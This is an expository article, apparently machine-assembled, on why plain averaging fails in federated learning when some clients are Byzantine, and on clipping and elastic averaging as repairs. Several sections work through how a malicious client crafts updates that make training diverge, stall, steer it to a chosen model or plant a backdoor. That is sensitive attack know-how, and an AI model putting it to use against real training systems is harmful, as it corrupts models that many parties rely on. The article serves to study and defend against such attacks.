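# Why averaging fails when some clients in federated learning are Byzantine, and the elastic and robust rules that replace it

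## Averaging in federated learning, and clients that send false updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold and do not share. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. Each party, such as a phone, hospital or bank, is called a client. It trains on its own records and sends only the result, called an update, to a central server, which merges the updates into a common model. The function that combines the updates into one vector is called the aggregation rule, and it is nearly always the arithmetic mean.

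The server never sees the data behind an update, so it cannot directly check whether the update is correct. McMahan and colleagues knew that clients might send corrupted updates but considered the problem outside the scope of their work.

### One training round

A model here is a list of numbers, the parameter vector $w$. Its loss on a dataset measures how badly it predicts that data, and the gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from $w$.

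Suppose there are $n$ clients, client $i$ holds $m_i$ examples, and together they hold $m$. Write $F_i(w)$ for the average loss on client $i$'s data. The aim is to minimise

$$F(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m} F_i(w),$$

which is just the average loss over the pooled data. At the start of round $t$ the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model $w_t$. Each of them computes something on its own data and sends back an update. The server combines what it receives into $w_{t+1}$, and the next round begins.

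In the simpler version, FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), each client computes a single gradient $g_i = \nabla F_i(w_t)$ over all its data. With every client taking part, the server then makes one step, with $\eta$ as the learning rate:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m}\, g_i.$$

The weighted sum equals $\nabla F(w_t)$ exactly, so the server takes the same step it would take with all the data on one machine.

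FedAvg (federated averaging) moves more of the work to the clients. Each selected client starts from $w_t$, takes several gradient steps of its own, and sends back the model $w_i$ at which it ends (or the change $w_i - w_t$, which carries the same information). The server averages the models:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{m_i}{m_{S_t}}\, w_i,$$

where $S_t$ is the set of selected clients and $m_{S_t}$ the number of examples they hold between them. Early versions of the paper had this sum running over all clients, selected or not; an erratum in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks* (2016) corrects it.

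The two methods coincide when each client takes one step on its full dataset. Then $w_i = w_t - \eta g_i$, and because the weights sum to one, the average of the models is the FedSGD step. With a second local step the methods no longer coincide, because each client computes its second gradient at a different point. For example, suppose two clients have equal amounts of data, the model has a single parameter, and the clients' losses are $F_1(w) = \tfrac12 w^2$ and $F_2(w) = \tfrac32 (w-2)^2$. The first loss is lowest at 0 and the second at 2, and the second curves three times as sharply. The pooled loss is lowest where $w + 3(w-2) = 0$, at 1.5, and FedSGD settles there. If each client instead trains until its own loss stops falling, the clients return 0 and 2, and the server's average is 1.

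Much of the literature on attacks treats only the easier setting. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that most earlier analyses assume the server queries every client in every round and each client takes a single step.

### Why the server averages

The mean is hard to improve on when clients are honest and their data are similar. A gradient computed from a small random batch of examples is a noisy estimate of the true gradient. If $n$ clients send independent estimates with the same expected value and standard deviation $\sigma$, their mean has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred clients give an estimate ten times less noisy than one. McMahan and colleagues saw this effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. Accuracy swung widely with one client per round, and averaging over more clients smoothed it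 out. FedAvg also greatly reduced communication. It reached about 85% accuracy on that task in 2,000 rounds, while ordinary training needed 197,500 updates to reach about 86%, and each update would have required a round in a federated setting.

It is less obvious that averaging whole models should work, because the loss of a neural network is not convex and the midpoint between two good models can have a high loss. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of handwritten-digit recognisers, each on its own 600 examples. When the two models started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model. FedAvg relies on this shared starting point, since every round begins from the same $w_t$.

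They also tested data that differed sharply between clients, dividing the images among 100 clients so that most had images of only two digits. With all 100 clients taking part in every round, averaging still brought their larger network to 99% accuracy, but it took 97 rounds, compared with 16 when they shuffled the images first. The mean also takes little computation and doesn't require a guess about how many clients send false updates. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for testing defences, still lists the mean as the standard choice in FedAvg and in later methods built on it.

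### Byzantine clients

A Byzantine client may send anything. The name comes from the "Byzantine generals problem", which Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed for distributed computing in 1982. Clients can be Byzantine because of malice, and González and colleagues also list hardware faults, software bugs and corrupted local data as causes. An honest client follows the protocol on its own data.

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) defined a strong threat model. Of $n$ clients, $f$ are Byzantine, and the server does not know which. The server is reliable, and honest clients send independent, unbiased estimates of the same gradient. The Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule, see the vectors that all the others send before choosing their own, and coordinate. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single such client can set the result of any fixed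 weighted average to any vector it chooses.

The theory assumes that an attacker can see the other clients' updates, although a phone in a real federation normally cannot. This assumption is useful because a guarantee that holds under it also holds against every weaker attacker, but it may make the theory too pessimistic about attacks that people can actually mount. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) tests attacks that require different amounts of information about other clients. "A Little Is Enough" uses the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates to place a false update within their normal spread. Inner product manipulation sends a negative multiple of the honest mean. Sign flipping reverses the client's own gradient and requires no information about other clients. An attacker who cannot see the other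 updates therefore cannot carry out the first two attacks exactly, but one whose data resemble everyone else's could presumably estimate the mean and standard deviation.

A client can also do harm without falsifying any computation. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels in its training set (in digit classification, every 3 becomes a 6 and every 0 becomes a 9) and then follows the training protocol, so its update is a correctly computed gradient on mislabeled data. Li and colleagues include this attack because someone who cannot alter the training software may still be able to edit the data.

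A Byzantine client could send any update computed from poisoned data, so a guarantee against arbitrary messages also covers data poisoning, provided the poisoned clients count towards $f$. It is less clear whether a guarantee against data poisoning covers arbitrary messages. Bad labels alone seem unlikely to yield a vector a thousand times too long, but *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that attacks through gradients and attacks through data are in some sense equivalent. An auditor who repeated a poisoned client's calculation on the client's data would find no error. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a standard assumption that nobody can distinguish an honest client from one that follows the protocol and lies only about its data.

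### When honest clients disagree

Heterogeneity is the difference between honest clients' data, which makes their updates differ. McMahan and colleagues expected it from the start, since one person's messages or photos are not a representative sample of everyone's.

In the two-client example above, suppose the server sends out the best pooled model, $w = 1.5$. The first client computes a gradient of 1.5 and the second computes −1.5. Both clients are honest, and both gradients are exactly right for their own data. More data of the same sort would not bring the gradients closer, because the difference is not due to sampling noise. Now suppose the second client is instead an attacker that has a copy of the first client's data and sends the gradient with its sign flipped, which is also −1.5. The server receives the same two numbers in both cases, so no calculation on them can determine whether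 the second client is honest.

Having more clients reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it. Cambus and colleagues illustrate this with six clients, five whose vectors stay fixed and a sixth whose vector moves away from the rest. If at most one client is Byzantine, the true honest average could be the average of any five of the six. They measure the difficulty by the size of the smallest ball that contains all these candidate averages. While the sixth vector is near the others, the ball is small, and a good rule should return a vector close to the honest average. As the sixth vector moves away, the ball grows, and the vectors are equally consistent with an attacker and an honest client with unusual data. A rule that discards outliers may then discard an update based on real data, which is why heterogeneity hurts robust rules even when nobody attacks.

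Local training adds to the spread of honest updates, since clients that take many steps drift towards their own optima. But Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that, with carefully chosen step sizes, more local steps reduced the lasting error due to Byzantine clients. Each honest update then averages more noisy gradients, which shrinks the part of the error due to noise but not the part due to heterogeneity.

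### Breakdown point and (f, κ)-robustness

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can move its result arbitrarily far from the honest values. Li and colleagues note that the mean has a breakdown point of $1/n$, so one bad client among $n$ is enough to make it fail.

No rule that uses only the clients' messages can have a breakdown point above one half. Suppose five clients send 0 and five send 1,000,000. The correct answer is 0 if the first five are honest and 1,000,000 if the other five are. The messages are identical in both cases, so any rule returns the same result in both and is wrong by at least 500,000 in one of them. The error grows without limit as 1,000,000 is replaced by larger numbers. Some defences break the tie by giving the server a small clean dataset or a few clients it trusts, but Li and colleagues observe that privacy often rules this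 out.

Only the clients that take part in a round affect it, and random selection can make the Byzantine fraction among them much higher than the overall fraction $\delta = f/n$. Allouah and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where the server picks one client per round, the probability of picking no Byzantine client in $T$ rounds is $(1-\delta)^T$. With a tenth of the clients Byzantine and 100 rounds, that is about 3 in 100,000. Li and colleagues had every client take part in every round of their experiments to avoid this problem.

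Staying below the breakdown point only means that the error is finite. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a condition that says how large it may be. A rule $A$ is (f, κ)-robust if, for all inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and every set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\left\| A(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \right\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \left\| x_i - \bar{x}_S \right\|^2,$$

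where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the inputs in $S$. In words: pick any $n-f$ of the messages and suppose that those are the honest ones. The squared distance from the rule's result to their mean must be at most κ times their average squared distance from that mean. The condition has to hold for every such set because the server cannot know which one is truly honest.

Suppose ten clients each send one number. Nine honest clients send 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, with mean 1.0, and one Byzantine client sends 1000. The average squared distance of the honest values from their mean is about 0.067, so a rule with κ = 1 must return something within about 0.26 of 1.0. If instead the client that sent 1000 is honest and the one that sent 0.6 is Byzantine, the honest mean is about 112, and a rule that returns 1.0 is off by about 111. The condition allows this error for any κ above about 1/8, because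 the average squared distance is now about 98,600. The permitted error therefore grows with the disagreement among honest clients.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues prove that κ can never be smaller than $f/(n-2f)$, which gives the value 1/8 for ten clients and one attacker. Suppose $n-f$ clients send 0 and $f$ send 1. If the zeros are the honest set, their spread is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest set might instead be all the ones plus $n-2f$ of the zeros. Its mean is then $f/(n-f)$ and its average squared spread is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. Dividing the squared error of returning 0 by this spread gives $f/(n-2f)$. The same argument shows that $f$ must be less than half of $n$. Otherwise the honest set could consist entirely of ones, so the rule would have to return both 0 and 1, and no κ would work.

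Bareilles and colleagues call (f, κ)-robustness the currently accepted notion, but caution that a published κ may be larger than the rule's true coefficient. A rule that satisfies the inequality for one κ also satisfies it for every larger κ, so a proof only establishes an upper bound. They define κ* as the smallest κ that satisfies the inequality, and show that some earlier bounds described as tight were loose.

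For a given κ, the error that remains after training depends on how much the honest clients' data differ. Let $G^2$ be an upper bound, over all models $w$, on the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. For smooth losses and full local gradients, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues show that a FedSGD-style method with an (f, κ)-robust rule reaches a model at which the squared length of the honest gradient is at most $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that shrinks as $1/T$. The $4\kappa G^2$ term vanishes when the honest clients have identical data, because $G$ is then zero, but otherwise it remains, and no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $\delta G^2$.

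Assuming a ceiling $G$ is questionable. In the two-client example, the average squared distance is $(w-3)^2$, which grows without limit, so no finite $G$ exists even for this simple problem. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) criticize the older theory for this reason, since it excludes even least-squares regression. Under a broader model of heterogeneity that covers least squares, they find that the breakdown point is lower than one half.

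## The arithmetic mean: how one client can decide the result

Lemma 1 in Blanchard and colleagues' paper covers the mean and every other rule that adds up the clients' vectors with fixed weights. Its short proof shows exactly what the attacker has to send.

### Lemma 1 and its proof

Let the clients send vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$, and let the server compute

$$F(V_1,\dots,V_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i,$$

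where every weight $\lambda_i$ is a fixed number other than zero. The lemma states that for any vector $U$, one Byzantine client can make $F$ equal to $U$.

For the proof, number the clients so that the Byzantine one comes last, and let it send

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left( U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i \right).$$

When the server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the other terms, those terms cancel and $U$ remains. The client has worked out what everyone else contributes, subtracted that from the result it wants, and divided by its own weight. This works for any number of honest clients and model parameters, however closely the honest vectors agree.

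In the earlier ten-client example, the nine honest values run from 0.6 to 1.4 and add up to 9. With equal weights of 1/10, the Byzantine client can make the mean equal any value $U$ by sending $10U - 9$. It sends −9 to get a mean of 0, and −59 to get −5. If it sends 1000, the mean is $1009/10 = 100.9$, about 72 times the largest honest value.

To hit $U$ exactly, the client has to know the sum of the other messages. A client that doesn't know it can simply send $nU$. The result is then

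$$U + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar{x}_H,$$

where $\bar{x}_H$ is the mean of the honest vectors. The miss is slightly smaller than the honest mean itself, however far away $U$ lies. A client that sends 1000 because it wants a mean of 100 gets 100.9, so its ignorance has cost it less than one per cent.

A client that only wants to do damage can send random values. In *Phocas*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) trained a handwritten-digit classifier with 20 clients and replaced six of the 20 gradients with random vectors, drawing each entry from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 200. Averaging failed, even though the attackers used no information about the other clients. Their vectors pointed in no particular direction, so the harm came from the vectors' length alone.

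Plain averaging can also fail without an attacker, as they showed in another test that imitated a fault in the communication hardware. For each of the first 1,000 coordinates of the gradient, they took one of the 20 values that the server received and flipped four of its bits. In the usual 32-bit format, three of those bits are the sign and the two highest bits of the exponent, so the flip reverses the sign of a typical small gradient entry and makes it roughly $10^{19}$ times as large. Of the rules they compared, only the two based on trimmed means withstood this.

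By contrast, a client that crashes and sends nothing does little harm. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server counts a missing message as a zero vector, so the mean in the ten-client example is 0.9.

Unequal weights don't help if they are fixed. FedAvg weights each client by its share of the data, so a client with 1% of the data has $\lambda = 0.01$. That client can still force any result by scaling up its message a hundredfold, because averaging doesn't limit the message's size. Weighting by data may even make the attack easier, because the server normally relies on clients to report how much data they have, and a Byzantine client could overstate its amount. Cambus and colleagues ignore data sizes in their averages for this reason.

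A weight of zero would exclude the attacker, but as Blanchard and colleagues note, the server would first need to detect which client is Byzantine. It could instead compute the weights from the messages, giving less weight to a vector far from the rest. The lemma would then no longer apply, because the weights would not be fixed. Several of the replacement rules compute weights this way.

### Squared distances and influence

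The mean is also the solution of a minimisation problem, and this form makes it easier to compare with the rules that replace it. Suppose the server looks for the vector $z$ with the smallest total squared distance to the clients' vectors:

$$D(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \| z - x_i \|^2.$$

The gradient of $D$ is $2\sum_i (z - x_i)$, which is zero only when $z$ is the mean. Each client in effect pulls $z$ towards its own vector with a strength proportional to its distance from $z$, and these pulls balance at the mean. In the ten-client example, the mean is 100.9. The Byzantine value is 899.1 above it and the nine honest values are on average 99.9 below it, so the Byzantine client pulls as strongly as the nine honest clients combined ($9 \times 99.9 = 899.1$).

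A client's influence is how far its message can move the aggregated result, as a function of its distance from that result. Suppose the other $n-1$ clients have mean $m$ and the last one sends $x$. The result is $m + (x-m)/n$, so the last client shifts it by $(x-m)/n$. If $d$ is the client's distance from the result, the shift is $d/(n-1)$, which grows linearly with $d$ and has no upper bound. For example, if nine clients have mean 1.0, the tenth moves the mean to 1.1 by sending 2, to 2.0 by sending 11, and to 100.9 by sending 1000.

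Averaging is reasonable when every client is honest. A client that reports 2 has evidence that the others lack, and the mean moves a tenth of the way toward 2. But the mean also moves a tenth of the way toward a report of 1000 or more, which an honest client would hardly ever send.

Instead of averaging, the server could choose the received vector with the smallest total squared distance to the others, but Blanchard and colleagues show that two cooperating attackers can defeat this rule. It works in the ten-client example, where the server picks 1.4, the value nearest to the mean of 100.9. Now suppose a second attacker joins as an eleventh client and sends exactly 100.9, the mean that the first attacker has shifted. The mean of all eleven values is still 100.9, and because the total squared distance is smallest at the mean, the server picks the second attacker's value. Krum, which Blanchard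 and colleagues propose instead, leaves the most distant vectors out of each sum of squared distances.

Because a single client has unlimited influence, the mean cannot be (f, κ)-robust for any finite κ once $f$ is at least 1. When the Byzantine client in the example sends 1000, the squared error is $99.9^2$, or about 9,980, while the honest spread is only 0.067, so κ would have to be about 150,000. When it sends 10,000, κ would have to be about 15 million. The attacker can raise the error without limit, and the honest spread doesn't change. Bareilles and colleagues allow their coefficient κ* to be infinite, as it is here. The error term in the training guarantee of Allouah and colleagues is proportional to κ, so the guarantee gives no finite error bound for the mean.

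### What happens over many rounds

A model can recover from a wrong result in one round. Suppose it has a single parameter $w$, and every honest client has the loss $\tfrac12 (w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 1$ and has gradient $w - 1$. If $w$ is already 1 and one of ten clients sends 1000, the mean gradient is 100, and a step size of 0.1 moves $w$ to −9. If all ten clients are honest from then on, each round removes a tenth of the error, and $w$ is within 0.1 of the right answer after 44 rounds.

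Training becomes unstable when the attack continues and each round adds more error than the honest clients remove. Let $f$ of the $n$ clients send the honest gradient reversed and multiplied by $s$, that is, $-s(w-1)$. The mean gradient is

$$\frac{(n-f) - fs}{n}\,(w-1).$$

Call the fraction $c$. After a step of size $\eta$, the error $w-1$ is $(1-\eta c)$ times what it was. For a small step size, the error shrinks if $c$ is positive. If $c$ is zero the model never moves, and if $c$ is negative the error grows in every round. The boundary lies at

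$$s = \frac{n-f}{f},$$

which is 9 for one attacker in ten and only 1.5 for four in ten. With one attacker in ten and $\eta = 0.1$, the error develops as follows.

| Multiplier $s$ | Error multiplied each round by | Error after 50 rounds, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.6 |
| 19 | 1.10 | 117 |

A model that starts at $w = 0$ with $s = 19$ reaches about −116 after 50 rounds, and its loss rises from 0.5 to nearly 6,900. The attacker's first message is 19, while each honest client sends −1. The attacker's later messages grow with the error because they are multiples of an honest gradient, which also grows. A smaller step size slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it. With $\eta = 0.01$, the error still grows by a factor of 1.01 per round, instead of 1.10. Adding honest clients raises the boundary for $s$, to 999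 for one attacker in a thousand, but an attacker who can send any number can still exceed it.

Larger multipliers end training almost immediately. In one attack that Xie and colleagues tried in *Phocas*, six of 20 clients sent the sum of all the correct gradients, reversed and multiplied by $10^{20}$. On the one-parameter loss with a step size of 0.1, two rounds of this attack would push the error past the largest number a 32-bit float can hold.

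With many parameters, the attacker's vector need not point exactly opposite to the honest gradient. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) state the condition as a negative inner product between the true gradient and the server's combined vector. A small gradient-descent step using the combined vector then raises the loss. In the one-parameter example, the inner product is negative exactly when $c$ is negative.

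### A measured collapse

Li and colleagues tested both sides of this boundary on CIFAR-10. They split the images at random among 20 clients, five of them Byzantine, and trained a small transformer network with FedSGD for 6,000 rounds. The attackers used inner product manipulation, in which each attacker sends a negative multiple of the honest mean. With five attackers among 20 clients, the boundary is at −3 times the honest mean.

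Without an attack, the mean reached an accuracy of 82.35%. With a multiplier of 0.5, the combined gradient was still 62.5% of the honest one, and accuracy was 81.22%. With a multiplier of 100, the combined gradient was about 24 times as long as the honest one and pointed the wrong way. Accuracy fell to 10.00%, which is what random guessing gives on ten classes. Under FedAvg, where each client took 50 local steps per round, a multiplier of 100 reduced accuracy from 80.19% to 10.00%.

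A quarter of the clients were Byzantine here, but by the same arithmetic, a single attacker among 20 clients would need a multiplier above 19, so 100 would be enough. The attackers didn't need to know the honest mean. When they added random noise to their own updates, with mean and variance 0.1 in each coordinate, accuracy with FedSGD was again 10.00%. In a model with a million parameters, noise that small in each coordinate adds up to a vector of length about 330.

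The boundary is less reliable for predicting the effect of attacks below it. In Li and colleagues' sign-flipping test, each attacker reversed its own gradient, so the multiplier was effectively 1 rather than 3, yet accuracy dropped to 57.62%. Sampling noise may be one reason. Five reversed gradients halve the useful part of each server step but leave the noise just as large, because the attackers' noise does not cancel the honest clients' noise. An attacker who sends a multiple of the honest mean shrinks the noise along with the signal. The one-parameter example has no noise, so it does not show this difference.

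### Divergence, stalling and steering

Divergence is the easiest failure to notice, since the loss shoots up and the parameters become huge. A stalled run is harder to notice because it can look like a finished one. At $s = 9$ in the example, the combined gradient is zero at every value of $w$, as it would be at the best model. Allouah and colleagues have the server keep the model with the smallest combined gradient, which is sensible with a robust rule. With the mean, this attack would make the combined gradient zero for every model, so the server would have no reason to prefer any of them to the one it started with.

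An attacker can also steer the training to a model of its choice. Suppose one client in ten wants the model to end at $w = 3$ instead of 1, and sends −18 in every round. The mean gradient is

$$\frac{9(w-1) - 18}{10},$$

which is zero at $w = 3$. With a step size of 0.1, the distance to 3 shrinks by 9% a round, and a model that starts at 0 is within 0.03 of the attacker's target after 50 rounds. The combined gradient shrinks smoothly the whole time, as in a healthy run. The individual messages would give the attack away, since at the end nine clients send 2 and one sends −18, but the mean doesn't show this.

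Here the attacker needs to know the shape of the honest loss but not what the other clients send. If it can see their messages, it can use Lemma 1 to reach its target model $w^*$ faster, in a single round. Under FedSGD, it makes the combined gradient equal to $(w_t - w^*)/\eta$, so the next model is $w^*$. Under FedAvg, it makes the average model equal to $w^*$ directly.

Attackers of neural networks usually aim for a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer on certain inputs while it works normally on ordinary ones. *SpectralKrum* (2025) lists backdoors, divergence and lost accuracy as the ways naive averaging fails. A backdoor has to survive the honest updates that follow it, so the attacker in the *RoFL* (2021) experiments waited until the model was already accurate, when honest updates change it very little. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, a single client that made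 up 2.5% of the participants and took part in every round kept the model more than 80% accurate on the attacker's objective.

### Limiting the length of each update

Since the damage comes from very long vectors, the obvious repair is to forbid them. The server could ignore every update longer than some threshold $M$. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* looks at this defence under the assumption that the attacker knows the threshold. Such an attacker always stays just within it, and *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) therefore treats the defence as equivalent to clipping, in which the server shortens long updates and keeps their direction:

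$$\text{clip}_M(x) = \frac{x}{\max(1, \|x\|/M)}.$$

Clipping leaves an update unchanged if its length is at most $M$. When clients send whole models, the server has to clip the change $w_i - w_t$, because clipping the model itself would pull all the parameters towards zero.

After clipping, each client contributes a vector of length at most $M/n$ to the mean, so changing the messages of $f$ Byzantine clients can move the mean by at most $2fM/n$. With $M = 2$ in the ten-client example, the message 1000 becomes 2, and the mean is 1.1 instead of 100.9. If the attacker sends −1000, the mean is 0.7, and any other message gives a mean from 0.7 to 1.1.

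Clipping also prevents the runaway growth in the one-parameter example. If the model is far from 1, the honest gradients are clipped to length 2 as well, so the nine honest clients together outweigh the attacker. The attacker does the most damage by sending 2 in every round, and the model then settles where $9(w-1) + 2 = 0$, at about 0.78. With $f$ attackers among $n$ clients and gradients clipped to length $M$, the model can end up $fM/(n-f)$ away from the best model. With four attackers among ten clients and the same clipping length, that distance is 1.33.

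This offset stays the same however long training goes on. Near the best model, the honest gradients approach zero, while the attacker can still send a vector of length $M$. At $w = 0.9$, each honest client sends −0.1, one attacker sends 2, and the mean is 0.11, which has the wrong sign. *Fall of Empires*, by Xie and colleagues, makes this point about robust rules in general. Limiting the distance between the server's vector and the true gradient does not guarantee that the two point the same way, and the limit constrains their directions least when training is about to converge.

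The threshold should therefore shrink as training proceeds. In FedAvg, the clients' updates also shrink when the learning rate falls, and *SparseFed* (2021) proposes lowering the threshold on the same schedule. *RoFL* recommends setting it relative to the current size of honest updates, but notes that the server has trouble estimating that size when some updates are malicious. Li and colleagues set it to the median length of all updates received so far, in a defence that also groups clients by the direction of their updates. As long as most clients are honest, attackers cannot push the median outside the range of honest lengths. But a median over the whole history presumably lags behind when updates are getting shorter.

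A low threshold distorts the mean even without attackers. With $M = 1$ in the ten-client example, the server shortens the four honest values above 1, and the mean of the nine honest clients falls from 1.0 to 0.89. Clipping shortens the longest updates the most, and those may well come from clients with unusual data. In the *MPAF* (2022) experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a lower threshold clipped more of the attackers' updates, but it also clipped more honest ones and made the model less accurate.

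In those experiments, attackers added fake clients to the federation, and the attack lowered accuracy even when the server clipped updates before computing a trimmed mean. Clipping limits each client's contribution but not the number of clients an attacker controls. If registering new clients is easy, an attacker can increase $f$ until the total $fM/n$ is large again.

Clipping also leaves the direction of an update unrestricted, so a patient attacker can still plant a backdoor. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested an attacker that scales each malicious update to exactly the permitted length. One such client defeated every clipping threshold that still allowed useful training. The backdoor worked about 90% of the time in one setting and nearly always in another, while the model's ordinary accuracy stayed at about 88% and 86% respectively. Monitoring accuracy alone would probably not have revealed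 the attack.

Length limits remain attractive because a server can enforce them even if it protects privacy by never looking at individual updates, and so can't easily compare them with one another. According to *Hammer and Anvil*, a system can do this efficiently with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method by which a client proves that its update is short enough without revealing the update.

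However, clipping the updates does not make the mean (f, κ)-robust. Suppose the nine honest clients all send values extremely close to 1.0, the threshold is 2, and the attacker sends 2. The result is about 1.1. The error stays at about 0.1 however small the honest spread becomes, so no finite κ is large enough. The error is larger when the threshold is too low for the honest updates. If the honest clients all send values near 100, the clipped mean is at most 2. Both errors arise because the server measures length from zero, while the honest updates lie somewhere else. Centered clipping measures distance from a moving estimate of where the honest updates are.

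## Elastic averaging: tying client models to the server model by a penalty

Clipping changes the messages before the server averages them, while elastic averaging changes how the average is used. Each client keeps its own model from one round to the next, and a penalty on distance ties that model to the server's. The server's model moves only part of the way towards the clients' models in each round. Zhang, Choromanska and LeCun (2014) proposed the method in *Deep learning with Elastic Averaging SGD* to speed up training over slow connections, not to resist faulty or hostile clients. It offers a little protection because one bad round can't overwrite anyone's model. But the server's step is still a weighted sum of the clients' models, so a single client can move the server's model as far as it likes.

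### The objective and its update rules

In FedAvg, the server's model replaces each client's model at the start of a round. In Elastic Averaging SGD (EASGD), client $i$ keeps its own model $x_i$, and the server keeps a separate model $\tilde{x}$, the centre. Training looks for the models that solve

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_n,\,\tilde{x}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_i,\xi_i)\big] + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\| x_i - \tilde{x} \|^2 \right),$$

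where $f(x_i,\xi_i)$ is the loss of client $i$'s model on a random batch $\xi_i$, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the tie. With the client models fixed, only the squared penalty depends on the centre, and the arithmetic mean of those models minimises it, so averaging is already built into the objective.

A gradient step of size $\eta$ on this objective gives one rule for the clients and one for the server. With $g_i$ for client $i$'s gradient and $\alpha = \eta\rho$, the rules are

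$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \eta\, g_i - \alpha\,(x_i - \tilde{x}), \qquad \tilde{x} \leftarrow \tilde{x} + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \tilde{x}).$$

The client and the centre move towards each other by the same amount, $\alpha(x_i - \tilde{x})$, as if a spring joined them. With $\beta = n\alpha$, the server's rule becomes

$$\tilde{x} \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\tilde{x} + \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i,$$

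so the centre moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way to the mean of the client models. If $\beta = 1$, it moves all the way, and the server's step is plain model averaging.

### Less communication and more exploration

Zhang and colleagues designed EASGD for a cluster of graphics processors that could each draw on the whole dataset. Sending a large model back and forth took a lot of time, so they let each client take many steps between contacts with the server. A weak penalty also allows what they call exploration. The loss of a neural network has many local optima, and a client that can move far from the server model may find a better one. An honest client can therefore be far from the server model for good reason, which makes distance a poor sign of an attack.

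In tests of elastic averaging on CIFAR-10, four clients contacted the server after every 1, 4, 16 or 64 steps. DOWNPOUR, an earlier asynchronous method, did best with contacts every 1 or 4 steps and became highly unstable at 16 and 64. A version of EASGD with momentum converged faster than the other methods at every setting and reached a lower test error. With 16 clients, it reached a test error of 21% about 11 times as fast as the best competing method. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. With eight clients, the momentum version reached 49% error 1.8 times as fast as DOWNPOUR, while contacting the server a tenth as often.

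All the clients had to start from the same random parameters. When Zhang and colleagues gave them different starting points, training got stuck, which fits McMahan and colleagues' finding that the average of two separately initialised models performs badly. *Distributed stochastic optimization for deep learning* (Zhang, 2016) extended EASGD to a tree-shaped network and studied when it gets trapped at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (Wang and Choromanska, 2025) describes two successors. One pulls clients towards leaders chosen from among them, and the other pulls them towards an average weighted by their gradients. In experiments, both converged faster than earlier methods of this kind.

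EASGD keeps the main statistical advantage of the mean. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a quadratic loss with independent gradient noise, the centre's eventual mean squared error falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of clients. But an attacker's errors need not have mean zero, so adding honest clients only dilutes them.

### What one false model does to the centre

Suppose the values in the ten-client example are whole models with one parameter each, and the centre starts at 1.0. With $\alpha = 0.05$, and therefore $\beta = 0.5$, the honest clients' pulls cancel and the server computes

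$$1.0 + 0.05 \times (1000 - 1.0) = 50.95.$$

Plain averaging would give 100.9, so elastic averaging halves the jump, but the attacker can make up for this by doubling its displacement. To put the centre at 0, for example, the attacker sends −19 instead of the −9 it would send under plain averaging. Lemma 1 applies with one extra known term, because each client's model has the fixed weight $\alpha$ in the server's sum and the centre's old value has the weight $1-\beta$.

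A client at distance $d$ from the centre moves it by $\alpha d$, so the client's influence grows linearly with distance and has no upper bound, as with the plain mean. An absolute-value penalty would exert the same pull at every distance.

In the asynchronous version, which Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments, the attacker doesn't need to compensate for $\alpha$. A client that contacts the server receives the current centre $\tilde{x}$, computes $\alpha(x_i - \tilde{x})$, and sends the result back for the server to add to the centre. A Byzantine client can therefore move the centre to any point $U$ by sending $U - \tilde{x}$. It needs no information about the other clients, and the centre stays at $U$ until the next client makes contact. The server could instead ask for the client's model and compute the difference itself, but a client that sent the same false model 20 times in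 a row would still move the centre 64% of the way to that model at $\alpha = 0.05$.

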